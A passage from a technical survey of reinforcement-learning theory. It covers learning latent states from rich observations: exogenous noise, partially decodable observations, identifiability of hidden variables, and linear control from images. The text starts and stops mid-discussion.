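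In a periodic maze with image observations, ACDF learned a decoder good enough for planning in 19 of 20 runs, while AC-State did so in only 1. Both succeeded in every run on the original mazes. Levine and colleagues describe AC-State's failures as edge cases. If the agent can stay in place in even one state, AC-State with K = D should succeed.

### A sample bound for a single run

*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024), by the same researchers, supplies the missing sample bound. Its algorithm, STEEL, uses repetition instead of resets. It plans a sequence of actions that leads to an untried transition whichever known state the agent starts in, and repeats that sequence. Because transitions are deterministic, the agent eventually enters a fixed cycle of states.

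STEEL finds the cycle's length by trying possible lengths from the longest down. At the right length, some classifier in F separates the observations at one position in the cycle from those at the others. If the length tried is too long, observations of the same state fall into both groups and such a classifier is unlikely to exist. STEEL uses the same test to decide whether a state is new. Each cycle adds at least one transition, so there are at most SA rounds.

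Observations taken close together may show the same traffic, so STEEL spaces its samples by the mixing time t, the number of steps after which the noise has nearly forgotten where it started. The user must supply upper bounds on t and on the number of states, N. A traffic light on a fixed timetable violates the assumptions because it never forgets its phase. Apart from logarithmic factors, STEEL takes on the order of

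(N·D·S²·A + S·A·t + (S²·D + S·t)/ε) · log|F|

steps. With high probability, it returns the exact transition table and a decoder with an error rate of at most ε in every controllable state, averaged over the long-run distribution of the noise. This is more of what a verifier needs than HOMER or MusIK guarantees, but it covers only environments without random controllable transitions.

STEEL found the exact model in all its test runs. It took about 1.9 million steps on locks with 20 states and 7.9 million on locks with 40 states, both with 512-bit observations. On the nine mazes it took 41 million steps, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 reported for AC-State and ACDF, which lack STEEL's guarantee. The classifier class was tiny in these tests because each classifier read one coordinate of the observation.

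### What video can teach

Video is much more plentiful than robot recordings that include actions. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran et al., 2024) studies what an agent can learn from video alone. If the noise is independent at each step, two methods provably find the latent states. Forward modelling predicts later frames, and temporal contrastive learning predicts whether two frames come from the same video. After this training on video, the number of episodes the agent needs to learn a task doesn't grow with log|Φ|.

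The nine mazes show the problem that exogenous noise causes. If all nine agents move at random, the video looks the same whichever one the learner will later control. Each maze has 68 positions, so a decoder that tracks all nine agents must distinguish about 3 × 10¹⁶ states, and one that tracks a single agent will probably track the wrong one. Misra and colleagues prove that, in general, no compact decoder trained on video and then frozen allows efficient learning afterwards. With action-labeled data, the same task can require exponentially fewer samples.

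In tests on a grid world and two shooting games, contrastive learning was especially prone to fail under exogenous noise. Forward modelling did better at first but got worse as the noise grew, while a method trained with action labels kept working.

Several videos together can contain more information than one. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) compares different datasets, assuming that every episode starts in the same controllable state. The agent's actions don't affect how the noise evolves, so differences in its behaviour can only appear in the controllable part of the state.

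### Random controllable transitions

If controllable transitions are random, fixed action sequences no longer reach each state reliably, so the agent has to choose actions based on what it observes. But if its policy uses an imperfect decoder, those actions may also depend on the traffic, and then the noise no longer cancels out of the predictions.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) allows random transitions but assumes that the observation, unlike a camera image, comes as a list of d separate variables, of which a few are controllable. Its algorithm, ExoRL, only has to find the controllable variables, and the number of samples it needs grows with log d.

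*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) handles images and random transitions if the agent can return to any earlier observation. The analysis relies on a property called coverability. If a reference distribution picks a controllable state and an action uniformly and lets the noise evolve on its own, no policy produces any observation-action pair more than SA times as often, where S and A are the numbers of controllable states and actions. This bound does not depend on the number of exogenous states. The SimGolf algorithm therefore needs a polynomial number of samples and only a function class that contains the optimal value function, but it takes too much computation to run. A faster algorithm, RVFS, needs stronger assumptions, including noise that is only weakly correlated over time. Both algorithms learn a policy for a given reward and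 do not return a latent model.

More recent work uses inverse models outside the conditions of these theorems. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a one-step inverse model on continuous states and states that AC-State's guarantees do not carry over. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses a similar loss to split a learned representation into controllable and uncontrollable parts. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) notes that multi-step inverse models remain vulnerable to distractors that move together with the controllable state, for instance when something else influences both the distractor and the agent's actions. It proposes choosing actions at random to address this. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) allows random controllable transitions, but it studies imitation learning. As of October 2026, there seems to be no algorithm that provably recovers the controllable states from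 images when transitions are random, using a polynomial number of samples and no resets to earlier observations.

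## Observations that do not fully determine the state

The algorithms described so far require every observation to reveal its latent state. A dirty lens or a blocked view can break this condition, because two states can then produce the same image. Suppose a robot stays in room 1 or room 2, and each photograph has a 10 per cent chance of looking as if it came from the other room. If the two rooms are equally likely, even the best decoder will be wrong 10 per cent of the time when it identifies the room from a single photograph. More training data gives a more precise estimate of this error rate but doesn't lower it.

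The decoded labels also don't form an MDP, because the next label depends on more than the current one. After two "room 1" labels in a row, room 1 is about 98.8 per cent likely, and the next label is "room 1" 89 per cent of the time. After "room 2" followed by "room 1", the two rooms are equally likely, and the next label is "room 1" 50 per cent of the time. If the learner counts transitions between labels, it estimates that the robot changes rooms in 18 per cent of steps, however long it counts.

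When observations do not fully determine the state, a policy with memory can do better than one without. Relying on the latest photograph gives the wrong room 10 per cent of the time, while a majority vote over the last three gives the wrong room 2.8 per cent of the time. In the worst case, learning a POMDP requires very long memories and an exponential number of episodes.

PCID's regression also gives different results when an image is ambiguous, because the best prediction is then a mixture of the backward vectors of the states that could have emitted the image. At level 2 of the stochastic combination lock, an image that both live states emit equally often gets the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is 0.8 away from each live state's own vector. The clustering threshold in PCID's proof is 0.004 for this lock, so the clustering routine would record the image as a new state.

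### How decoding errors add up

Suppose a decoder is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy acts on the decoder's labels. If a second policy follows the same rule but sees the true states, and both run with the same random draws, they take the same actions until the first decoding error. As in PCID's guarantee, the probability of at least one error in an H-step episode is at most Hε, whether or not the errors are independent.

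If the total reward per episode is at most 1, the policy therefore loses at most Hε. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, this bound is 0.2, close to the 18 per cent chance of at least one error when errors are independent. With 100 steps, that chance is 63 per cent, but the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. If the reward at each step is at most 1, an error at step h loses at most the rewards from that step on, so the total loss is at most εH(H + 1)/2.

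The error rate ε must hold for the states that this policy visits. If ε is an average over the training data, a policy that spends more time in states where the decoder is less accurate can make many more errors.

This bound applies to a decoder and a policy that the learner already has. It doesn't show that PCID or HOMER can find them. PCID needs each new decoder to be very accurate, but ambiguous observations cause some decoding error that more episodes can't remove.

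### PCID on a noisy lock

Du and colleagues tested this case with Lock-Gaussian, the noisy version of their combination lock. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the three numbers that mark the latent state, and makes the other H numbers pure noise. They tried σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

The best way to tell the two live states apart is to compare their two marker numbers. This comparison is wrong less than once in a trillion observations at σ = 0.1, about once in 5,000 at σ = 0.2 and about once in 110 at σ = 0.3.

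With linear decoders, PCID did about as well on the lock with little noise as without noise, but its performance fell as σ rose. At σ = 0.3 it failed to solve the 40-level stochastic lock within 100,000 episodes. With two-layer neural networks, it did well at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but at σ = 0.3 it failed on the 30-level lock, whether or not transitions were random.

Du and colleagues expected the decline because σ = 0.3 severely violates decodability. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain these failures, because in both cases there were good policies that PCID failed to learn. In the 40-level lock, a policy that compared the two marker numbers would never confuse one live state with another in about 69 per cent of episodes, which is enough to earn more than half the best reward. In the deterministic lock, a fixed sequence of actions earns the full reward without any decoding.

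PCID's theorem doesn't cover these conditions. By the estimate in its proof, decoding errors at σ = 0.3 could shift the backward vectors by about 5, ignoring constants, although no two of these vectors can be more than 2 apart. At σ = 0.2 the estimated shift is about 0.1, which is still larger than the 0.03 gap between states that the proof guarantees, but PCID did well there.

With neural networks, PCID almost always earned its first reward within 100,000 episodes, even when its average reward stayed low. Du and colleagues suggest that in those cases it either explored successfully and then exploited poorly, or needed a few more episodes.

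### Decoding from a short history

Sometimes a few recent observations reveal a state that one observation doesn't. A single camera image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, and the robot needs its speed to decide how hard to brake. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls an environment m-step decodable if some function recovers the latent state from the last m observations and the actions between them. The function has to be right only on sequences that can occur. A block MDP is the case m = 1.

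If there are only O possible observations, the agent can treat each window of m observations and m − 1 actions as one large state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. Learning then takes on the order of O^m·A^m/ε² episodes, times a polynomial in H. With 100 observations, four actions and m = 4, there are 6.4 billion windows.

Efroni and colleagues prove a lower bound of order A^m/ε², so the exponential dependence on memory is partly unavoidable. They reuse the hard POMDPs of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which have deterministic transitions. A record of all the actions since the start therefore identifies the state, and an example with m steps is m-step decodable. The agent can work out its state from this record, but not which actions lead to the reward.

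Efroni and colleagues conjecture that the factor O^m is unnecessary, and they give a method that avoids it but introduces a factor A^H.

For images, O^m is too large to be a useful bound. OLIVE handles m = 1 but doesn't extend to longer windows. Its proof requires that, given the current state, the future doesn't depend on the policy that brought the agent there, and this fails if the next action also depends on the previous observation. In one two-step decodable example, OLIVE needs a number of samples proportional to the number of possible observations.

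The repaired algorithm, m-GOLF, runs a loop like OLIVE's on value functions that take a window as input, but judges them by their squared errors instead of their average errors. Unlike OLIVE, it collects data for each step h by running the most optimistic surviving function's policy through step h − m and then taking random actions through step h.

The proof replaces the policy's actions inside the window with those of an imaginary policy that depends on the latent state and the current observation but not on how the agent got there. The imaginary policy takes each action with the same average frequency as the real one, so the windows have the same distribution. The agent can't run this policy because it doesn't observe the latent state, but random actions match it with probability at least of order 1/A^m, which gives the factor A^m in the sample bound.

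If the total reward per episode is at most 1, m-GOLF needs on the order of H²A^mS·log N/ε² rounds of H episodes each, where N is the effective size of the function class. The bound doesn't depend on the number of observations. For the values in the earlier table (10 states per level, four actions, 20 levels, ε = 0.1 and a million-weight network), the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁴ episodes for m = 1 and 4.5 × 10¹⁶ for m = 4. At m = 20, A^m is about 10¹², the number of possible action sequences.

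The function class must contain the optimal value function, and a second class must contain the result of one step of planning from any function in the first. Efroni and colleagues couldn't remove the second condition. Their algorithm returns a policy, not a decoder or a latent model.

### Blocks with occasional wrong observations

Exact decoding from a fixed window is still a strict assumption. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which exact decoding may be impossible from any finite window. In a δ-perturbed block MDP, each observation comes from the state's own block with probability 1 − δ and from an arbitrary distribution with probability δ. That distribution can produce observations that look like another state's. The two-room example is such a model with δ = 0.1.

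An agent in this model can at best know its belief, the probability of each latent state given everything it has seen and done. Song and colleagues define two errors in terms of the belief b_h at step h:

- The decodability error is the average of 1 − max_s b_h(s), the chance that the best guess from the whole history is wrong.
- The belief contraction error is the average distance between b_h and the belief computed from only the last L steps, starting from a uniform guess.

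A small decodability error means that the agent can work out the state, whereas a small contraction error means only that old observations no longer matter. If the robot stays in one room, a long history identifies the room and the decodability error shrinks towards zero. If it lands in a random room at every step, earlier photographs don't help identify the current room, so the latest photograph alone gives the full belief. The contraction error is then zero, but the decodability error stays at 10 per cent.

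Song and colleagues prove that, for any transitions, the contraction error after L steps with S states is at most 2√S·(8δ)^{L/2}. With δ = 0.01 and ten states, the bound is 0.51 for two steps, 0.04 for four and 0.003 for six. It gives no guarantee once δ reaches 1/8. An earlier bound for a broader class of POMDPs shrank by less than one part in a trillion per step, however small δ was.

A confident wrong guess takes several observations to correct. With δ = 0.01, suppose the agent initially gives the true state a probability of 0.0001. One correct observation raises this to about 0.01, a second to about 0.5 and a third to 0.99. Because the agent is still almost completely wrong after the first observation, one can't prove steady progress by tracking only the distance between the two beliefs. Song and colleagues instead track this distance multiplied by the largest ratio between the beliefs'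 probabilities.

The decodability error is always at most δ in this model. If transitions are deterministic, it also falls exponentially with h, since each observation tends to sharpen the belief and the transitions can't spread it out. The proof's rate is (1728δ)^{(h−1)/6}, which decreases with h only when δ is below about 0.0006.

These results apply when the set of possible observations is small enough to enumerate. The guarantee for learning with a window of L steps gives a running time of order (XA/δ)^{O(L)}, where X is the number of possible observations. Song and colleagues deliberately leave out function classes, so their theorems don't show how to learn from images in a perturbed block MDP.

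### Training with access to the latent state

A simulator can record the latent state during training even if the robot won't see it later. In privileged expert distillation, engineers train an expert policy that sees the latent state, then train a student policy to imitate the expert's actions from recent observations.

Recorded states can make learning much more efficient. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Yang Cai and others showing that, with the states, decodable POMDPs can be learned in polynomial time whatever the window length. Learning without them can require A^L samples. In a block MDP, the recorded states also turn decoder learning into ordinary regression on labelled images, which avoids the gap between exploring and predicting that Golowich and colleagues proved.

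The student's weakness is that the expert never shows it how to look for information, because the expert sees everything and doesn't need to look. For example, if a robot had to listen at two doors to learn which one is safe, the expert would open the safe one without listening.

For deterministic transitions, Song and colleagues prove that a student with a window of L steps loses at most O(δ) + 2H√S·(8δ)^{L/2} compared with the expert, where δ bounds the decodability error at each step. With δ = 0.01, H = 20 levels and S = 10 states, the second term drops to 0.005 at L = 8. The constant inside O(δ) is several thousand, so at this δ the useful first term is 2Hδ = 0.4, which follows from the bound on the decodability error.

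With random transitions, a longer window may not help. In one counterexample, the state is a fresh coin flip at every step, the observation is wrong with probability δ, and the reward is 1/H each time the action matches the state. An expert that sees the state matches it every time. A policy that sees only observations matches it at all H steps with probability at most (1 − δ)^H, which is 37 per cent for δ = 0.01 and H = 100.

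The loss in reward is much smaller. The best policy without access to the state copies the observation and earns 0.99 on average. A student trained to reproduce the expert's action frequencies chooses actions at random according to its belief and earns 0.9802. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this extra loss here because it optimises the reward directly. For a task that fails at the first wrong action, though, the relevant figure is the 37 per cent.

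### Simulated robots

Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, all controlled from images. The student and the reinforcement learner normally saw the last three images. Without added noise, the student did best on all three robots and trained faster, provided it chose its own actions during training and the expert labelled the actions it should have taken. A student trained only on recordings of the expert was competitive on the walker but worse on the dog and humanoid.

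They also varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps to see whether errors build up. The shortfall of the student trained on recordings grew strongly with episode length, even after they normalised the reward by that length. The other student's shortfall grew less, probably because it had practised recovering from its own mistakes.

To make transitions random, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to the motors of the humanoid and the dog. Reinforcement learning's advantage over the student generally grew with the noise. Longer windows didn't help the student. They sometimes helped the reinforcement learner but required more computing time. These results agree with the theory, although motor noise is much milder than a coin flip at every step.

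Confusing two states is harmless if the expert acts the same way in both. Song and colleagues therefore define an action-prediction error, which measures uncertainty about the expert's action instead of the state, and prove that it can replace the decodability error in their bound. They then trained experts with extra motor noise to make them behave more smoothly. When the students' environment had noise of 0.2, some experts trained with more noise taught better than the one trained at 0.2. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the students' environment had no noise.

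### Measuring the failure from data

If a simulator records the states, one can train a network to predict them from recent observations and test it on new data. Song and colleagues did this with 2,000 training episodes, 100 test episodes and windows of one to five images. The error was largest in the first few steps and never reached zero. They scaled each state variable so that always predicting its average would give an error of about 1. Errors were as low as 0.006 for joint angles such as the left elbow's, but reached 0.64 to 0.82 for the angular velocities of the ankles, hips and shoulders.

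High error in such a test may come from a small network, too little data, poor training or too short a window, so Song and colleagues don't claim that it disproves decodability. Low error is stronger evidence, because no network can beat the best possible decoder on average. If the set of states is finite and a decoder makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent test observations, its error rate is below one in ten thousand with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to the policy that produced the test data, because another policy may visit more ambiguous states.

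Measuring how fast old information fades is harder, since nobody can observe the true belief. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict a probability distribution over states from two to five images, and compared them with a network that saw ten. The difference shrank slightly with more images, and motor noise barely affected it. The difference was largest for the dog, the robot on which reinforcement learning came closest to the best result, so this measure alone doesn't predict performance. The error in predicting the expert's action was more useful, since experts whose actions were predicted with lower error generally produced better students.

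Without recorded states, the learner can check for ambiguity only through its consequences. In a block MDP, the current observation and action contain everything that helps to predict the next observation. The learner can therefore train one predictor on these alone and another on a longer history, then compare them on fresh data. In the room that the robot never leaves, predicting the next label from the current one fails 18 per cent of the time, and using a long history reduces this to 10 per cent. A clear gap indicates that decodability fails, unless the first predictor was badly trained.

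This test is an inference from the definition of a block MDP, not a published method. It misses ambiguity that history can't resolve. For example, if the state is an independent coin flip at every step, the two predictors do equally well even though the best decoder is wrong with probability δ.

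## Which hidden states data can identify

Even when every observation reveals its latent state, unlimited data may not determine what the latent states are. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observations. Identifiability is a property of the model, so if a model lacks it, neither more data nor a better estimation method helps.

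In one of their examples, a computer simulates a coin by drawing a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it reports heads unless the number is negative. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so flips can identify this ratio but not μ and σ separately. For example, the chance is 69 per cent both for μ = 1 and σ = 2 and for μ = 5 and σ = 10. Many results about hidden states are weaker in the same way, showing that data determine the states only up to certain harmless changes.

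### Splitting a state without changing anything

In the example by Misra and colleagues, one of three states splits into two parts that emit 80 and 20 per cent of its observations. Data can't reveal the split. The probability of moving into the larger part is 0.8 times the probability of moving into the original state, but once the agent is there, each observation is 1/0.8 times as likely, so the probability of seeing any particular observation next is unchanged. What happens afterwards is also unchanged, because both parts lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

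Misra and colleagues choose the simplest description of a block MDP. A block MDP is in canonical form if two observations come from the same state exactly when they are kinematically inseparable, meaning that they share the same past and the same future. Every block MDP has such a form, so the definition settles what counts as a state without excluding any environment.

The choice of description affects S and η_min, which appear in the sample bounds. Splitting a state so that one part emits one in a million of its observations raises S by one and lowers η_min to at most one in a million, although the environment hasn't changed. Merging inseparable states adds their maximum probabilities of being reached, because the same policy is best for reaching all of them. The canonical form therefore has the fewest states and the largest η_min of all the equivalent descriptions.

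Du and colleagues instead guarantee identifiability by assuming γ-separability. That assumption is stricter than necessary, because it also excludes states that share a past but have different futures, which an agent can tell apart by trying actions in each.

### States without names

Data can never determine the names of the states. Suppose we swap the names of two live states at one level of the combination lock, along with their rows and columns in the transition table and their sets of images. Every sequence of observations and actions keeps the same probability. A lock with 50 levels and three states per level has 6^50, or about 10^39, ways to name the states within their levels, and all of them fit any dataset equally well.

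Data cannot determine how the hidden states are labeled, so PCID's theorem guarantees only that the discovered states match the true ones one to one. The labels don't affect planning, since a policy for reaching a state works whatever the state is called. Some states can also be recognized from the transition table. For example, the dead state is the one that never leads back to the others.

### From a list of states to separate variables

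A list of states becomes very long when many things can vary independently. A kitchen with 18 appliances that are each on or off has 262,144 states. Causal representation learning, a separate research tradition, tries to recover the 18 variables themselves from images, along with how they affect one another.

Identifying the variables that make up a hidden state is harder than identifying the list of states. Suppose a room has four equally likely states, depending on whether the door is open and whether the light is on. We could instead describe each state by whether the door is open and whether the answers to those two questions match. These two variables are also independent, have even odds, and determine the state. A list of four numbered states therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

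With continuous variables there are infinitely many alternatives. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, which set a ball's position and its brightness. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂², so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that samples u₁ and u₂, undoes the rotation and renders the ball produces the same distribution of images. But in that model, each variable affects both the ball's position and its brightness.

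Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical method for recovering independent signals from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear and the signals are not Gaussian, the rotation problem disappears. For example, two independent variables that are uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square. If the square is tilted, each coordinate reaches its extreme values only at a corner, where the other coordinate is fixed, so the rotated coordinates are not independent.

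When the mixing is nonlinear, as in camera images, independence is not enough to identify the hidden variables. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. One way to build them from two independent uniform variables is to turn each into a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and turn the results back into uniform variables. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both old ones. For example, if both old variables are 0.5, so are both new ones, and raising only the first old variable to 0.9 moves both new variables to 0.82.

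*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to neural networks designed to give each factor of variation its own coordinate. It proves that for any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. Images alone can't determine which set of variables produced them, so a method that recovers one set perfectly gets the others wrong.

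Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six parameter settings and 50 random seeds each, on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. The theorem covers arbitrary data, so real images might have enough structure for some method to work. But that method would depend on an assumption about the structure, which they ask researchers to state.

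### What time and interventions add

Hyvärinen and colleagues review two remedies. One uses the order of the observations in time, and the other records an additional variable that changes the distribution of the hidden ones. As an example of the first, suppose z₁ and z₂ evolve separately, and each is correlated with its own previous value, at 0.9 for z₁ and 0.1 for z₂. After the rotation, u₁ has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous value of u₂. If we know that the true variables don't influence each other, this correlation rules out the rotation. If z₁ and z₂ both had correlations of 0.9, the correlation between u₁ and the previous value of u₂ would be zero, and the rotation would still fit.

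In most environments the variables influence each other, so a correlation of 0.4 might be a real effect. Interventions provide better evidence. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows which variables someone intervened on at each step, but not what values they took. Even then, if every intervention targets both of two variables or neither, no method can separate them in some environments. One example is a ball that moves in two dimensions, because any two perpendicular axes can describe its motion equally well.

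The interventions also limit how much of each variable is identifiable. Suppose a ball lies in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box without changing its position within the box. We can then learn from data that the intervention controls which box the ball is in, but the position within the box could belong to any variable. The method of Lippe and colleagues identifies the part that the intervention changes, which they call the minimal causal variable.

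Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues need less information in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*. They use pairs of images from before and after random interventions, without knowing what the interventions changed.

### The BISCUIT theorem

An agent usually knows what action it took but not which variables the action affected. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) proves an identifiability theorem for this case. The theorem assumes that K hidden variables together determine the image, and that different values of these variables always produce different images. This resembles decodability but is stricter about noise, because anything that changes the image has to count as one of the variables.

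At each step, the learner also records an external input, such as the position of a robot arm. For each variable, the input and the previous state determine a hidden yes-or-no value, which indicates whether the arm interacts with that variable. This value selects one of two distributions for the variable's next value. Given the previous state and these yes-or-no values, the variables at a step are independent.

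To see why having only two distributions per variable helps, suppose an interaction raises the mean of z₁ or z₂ from 0 to 1. Across the four combinations of interactions, each true variable has two possible means, but the rotated variable u₁ has three (0, 0.71 and 1.41), and so does u₂ (−0.71, 0 and 0.71). A yes-or-no value per variable allows only two means, so the rotation doesn't fit.

With more variables, the theorem needs two conditions:

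- **Distinct interaction patterns.** From any previous state, whether the agent interacts with one variable must not determine whether it interacts with another. This excludes variables that it always touches together.
- **Enough variation in the effects.** Let Δ be the logarithm of the ratio between a variable's density with the interaction and without it. Either Δ must be a curved function of the variable, or its slope must depend on the previous state in a sufficiently different way for each variable.

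For Gaussian variables with fixed variance, Δ is a straight line whose slope is proportional to the shift in the mean. If each interaction adds a fixed amount, the slopes never change and the second condition fails. If an interaction resets a variable to zero, the shift depends on the value the variable would otherwise have taken, so the condition can hold.

Under these conditions, any model of this form that exactly reproduces the distribution of the data recovers the true variables, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one. The number of different inputs can be small. With m inputs, each variable has a pattern of m yes-or-no values, and there are 2^(m−1) − 1 usable patterns after leaving out the two constant ones and counting opposite patterns as one. If the interactions don't depend on the previous state, six inputs are therefore enough for 18 variables, whereas an earlier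 method needed at least 37.

To test the theorem, Lippe and colleagues trained a neural network on images from a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, such as whether the microwave was on. They measured R², the share of each true variable's variation that its matching learned coordinate explains. It averaged 0.96, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for three earlier methods. The network didn't fully separate the egg from the plate, probably because the agent can hold only one of them at a time and they can't occupy the same place. In a second simulator, where a three-fingered robot pushes a cube, R² averaged 0.97, even though the effect of a push isn't strictly yes-or-no, since it depends on the fingers' speed and direction.

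### How the two traditions differ

BISCUIT's theorem assumes that the learned model matches the true distribution exactly, which only unlimited data could guarantee. It doesn't give the number of images needed to reach a given R². AC-State's proof has the same limitation. PCID's theorem does bound the decoder's error rate after a stated number of episodes.

The drawback of the block MDP guarantees is that they depend on the number of states S, which is 262,144 for a kitchen with 18 on-off variables. BISCUIT's result suggests that a learner might need far fewer kinds of interaction than there are states, but it does not give a sample bound.

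The traditions also treat exploration differently. In the kitchen, Lippe and colleagues collected data by choosing valid actions at random, which was enough to reach the situations that mattered. In a combination lock, random actions would produce almost no interactions at the later levels. BISCUIT's theorem assumes distinct interaction patterns, whereas a block MDP algorithm has to find policies that produce the data it needs.

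*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines factors by how they act on observations rather than by how often their values occur, so its results don't change when some values are more common in the data than others. Kinematic inseparability is similar because its definition covers every distribution over previous observations and actions. *Mechanistic Independence* also requires factors to be irreducible, which rules out artificial splits within a factor, much as the canonical form rules out artificial splits of a state.

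An algorithm that joined the traditions would have to find the variables from images while choosing its own actions, using a number of episodes polynomial in the number of variables. ExoRL does part of this, but takes the variables as input.

### Calling a state "collision"

A specification might forbid a robot from colliding with anyone, but a learned model contains only numbered states, so someone has to label the ones that represent collisions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that, without more direct supervision, even data from interventions identify causal variables only up to an equivalence that allows reordering.

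Lippe and colleagues suggest using a few labelled samples to match the learned variables to the true ones. In a block MDP with a perfect decoder, one labelled image per state is enough, provided that every image from a state has the same correct label.

That condition can fail in canonical form. Suppose a robot brushes against a person one time in five when it enters a narrow corridor, however it enters, and the contact doesn't affect what happens next. Whichever state and action led into the corridor, images with contact are a quarter as likely as images without it. Because this ratio is constant and both kinds of image lead to the same future, they belong to one state, and a correct learner has no separate state for the collision. If one way of entering caused contact more often than another, the ratio would vary and the learner could separate them.

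In this case the label has to be a probability. Each image is a fresh draw from its state, so 20 per cent of images from the corridor state show contact under every policy. A policy that enters the corridor in 1 per cent of episodes therefore causes contact there in 0.2 per cent of all episodes, which is 20 times a permitted rate of one in ten thousand. If the share of corridor images showing contact changes with the policy, the decoder has merged states. This test detects the merging even when the merged states lead to the same places.

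A low permitted collision rate requires many labels. Suppose a lock has 150 states, and we want 95 per cent confidence that none of the states we call safe shows a collision more than once in 10,000 images. That takes about 80,000 collision-free images from every state, or 12 million labels. A simulator that records contacts can supply the labels automatically, but if the data came from a real robot, people would have to check the images one by one.

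Labelling a learned variable after training doesn't make it accurate. In the cube experiment, BISCUIT learned, without collision labels, a variable that indicates whether the robot is touching the cube. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real collisions it detects with the share of its detections that are real, was 50 per cent. This is far better than chance, since collisions occurred in only about 5 per cent of the frames, and many of the errors were detections one frame too early. But a verifier that used this variable to define a collision would compute the probability that the variable indicates contact, rather than the probability of an actual collision.

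## Continuous hidden states

A kitchen appliance is on or off, but a robot arm's joint can be at any angle. The state of an arm with six joints consists of six angles and six angular velocities, and these 12 numbers can take infinitely many values. Dividing each number's range into ten parts gives 10^12 cells, which raises the first term of HOMER's bound to 10^96. HOMER's theorem wouldn't apply to the cells anyway, because two arm states in the same cell have slightly different transition probabilities.

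Theorists have instead described the hidden state as a vector of d_s numbers and made an assumption about how it changes over time. Each observation still reveals the state, and the decoder class Φ still contains the true decoder φ⋆, but φ⋆ now maps an image to a vector. The action is a vector of d_a numbers, such as joint torques.

### Linear motion seen through a camera

Mhammedi, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Linear Quadratic Regulator from Nonlinear Observations*, study a state that moves according to

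s_{t+1} = F·s_t + G·u_t + w_t,

where u_t is the control, w_t is Gaussian noise, and F and G are fixed matrices. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control, so the agent pays for straying from zero and for using force. If the agent sees s_t and knows the matrices, this is a classical problem, the linear quadratic regulator, and in the long run the best control is a fixed matrix K times the state. Here the agent sees only images and the cost of each step, and doesn't know F or G.

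Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm, RichID, finds the state by predicting past controls from the current image x. They also describe problems with two more obvious regressions. The first looks for a decoder f and a matrix M such that M times the controls matches f(x), but setting both to zero gives a perfect fit. The second predicts the image from the controls. It has no clear guarantee, because the noise in the state passes through an unknown nonlinear function before it reaches the image.

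Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0 and moves as s_{t+1} = 0.5·s_t + u_t + w_t, with independent Gaussian controls u_t and noise w_t of variance 1. If the state after two steps is s, the best guesses for the first and second controls are 0.2s and 0.4s. The image x determines s and contains no other information about the controls, so predicting them from x by least squares gives 0.2·φ⋆(x) and 0.4·φ⋆(x). With several dimensions, least squares gives φ⋆ up to a linear transformation. PCID's regression works the same way, except that it predicts the previous state and action.

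The argument requires Gaussian noise. If the state were u + w, where w is 5 or −5 with equal probability, the regression would predict the same control, about 0.5, for the states 5.5 and −4.5.

RichID has three phases:

1. The agent applies random Gaussian controls and learns a first decoder by predicting the most recent ones. The predictions have more coordinates than the state, so principal component analysis reduces them to d_s.
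2. RichID treats the decoder's outputs as true states, estimates F, G and the cost by least squares, and computes the best K for these estimates.
3. It learns a new decoder for each step of the episode, using data from the controller it has just computed.

The third phase is necessary because the first decoder is accurate only on states that random controls produce. To learn the decoder for step t + 1, the agent runs its controller up to step t with a little Gaussian noise added to each control, then applies noise alone for a few more steps. RichID predicts this noise from the images to recover s_{t+1} − F·s_t, the part of the new state that doesn't follow from the old one. It then adds F times its previous estimate of the state. Its errors grow at most linearly with t, whereas a simpler regression that trains each decoder on the output of the last could multiply errors at every step.

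For episodes of H steps, RichID needs

C·(d_s + d_a)^16·H⁴·log|Φ| / ε⁶

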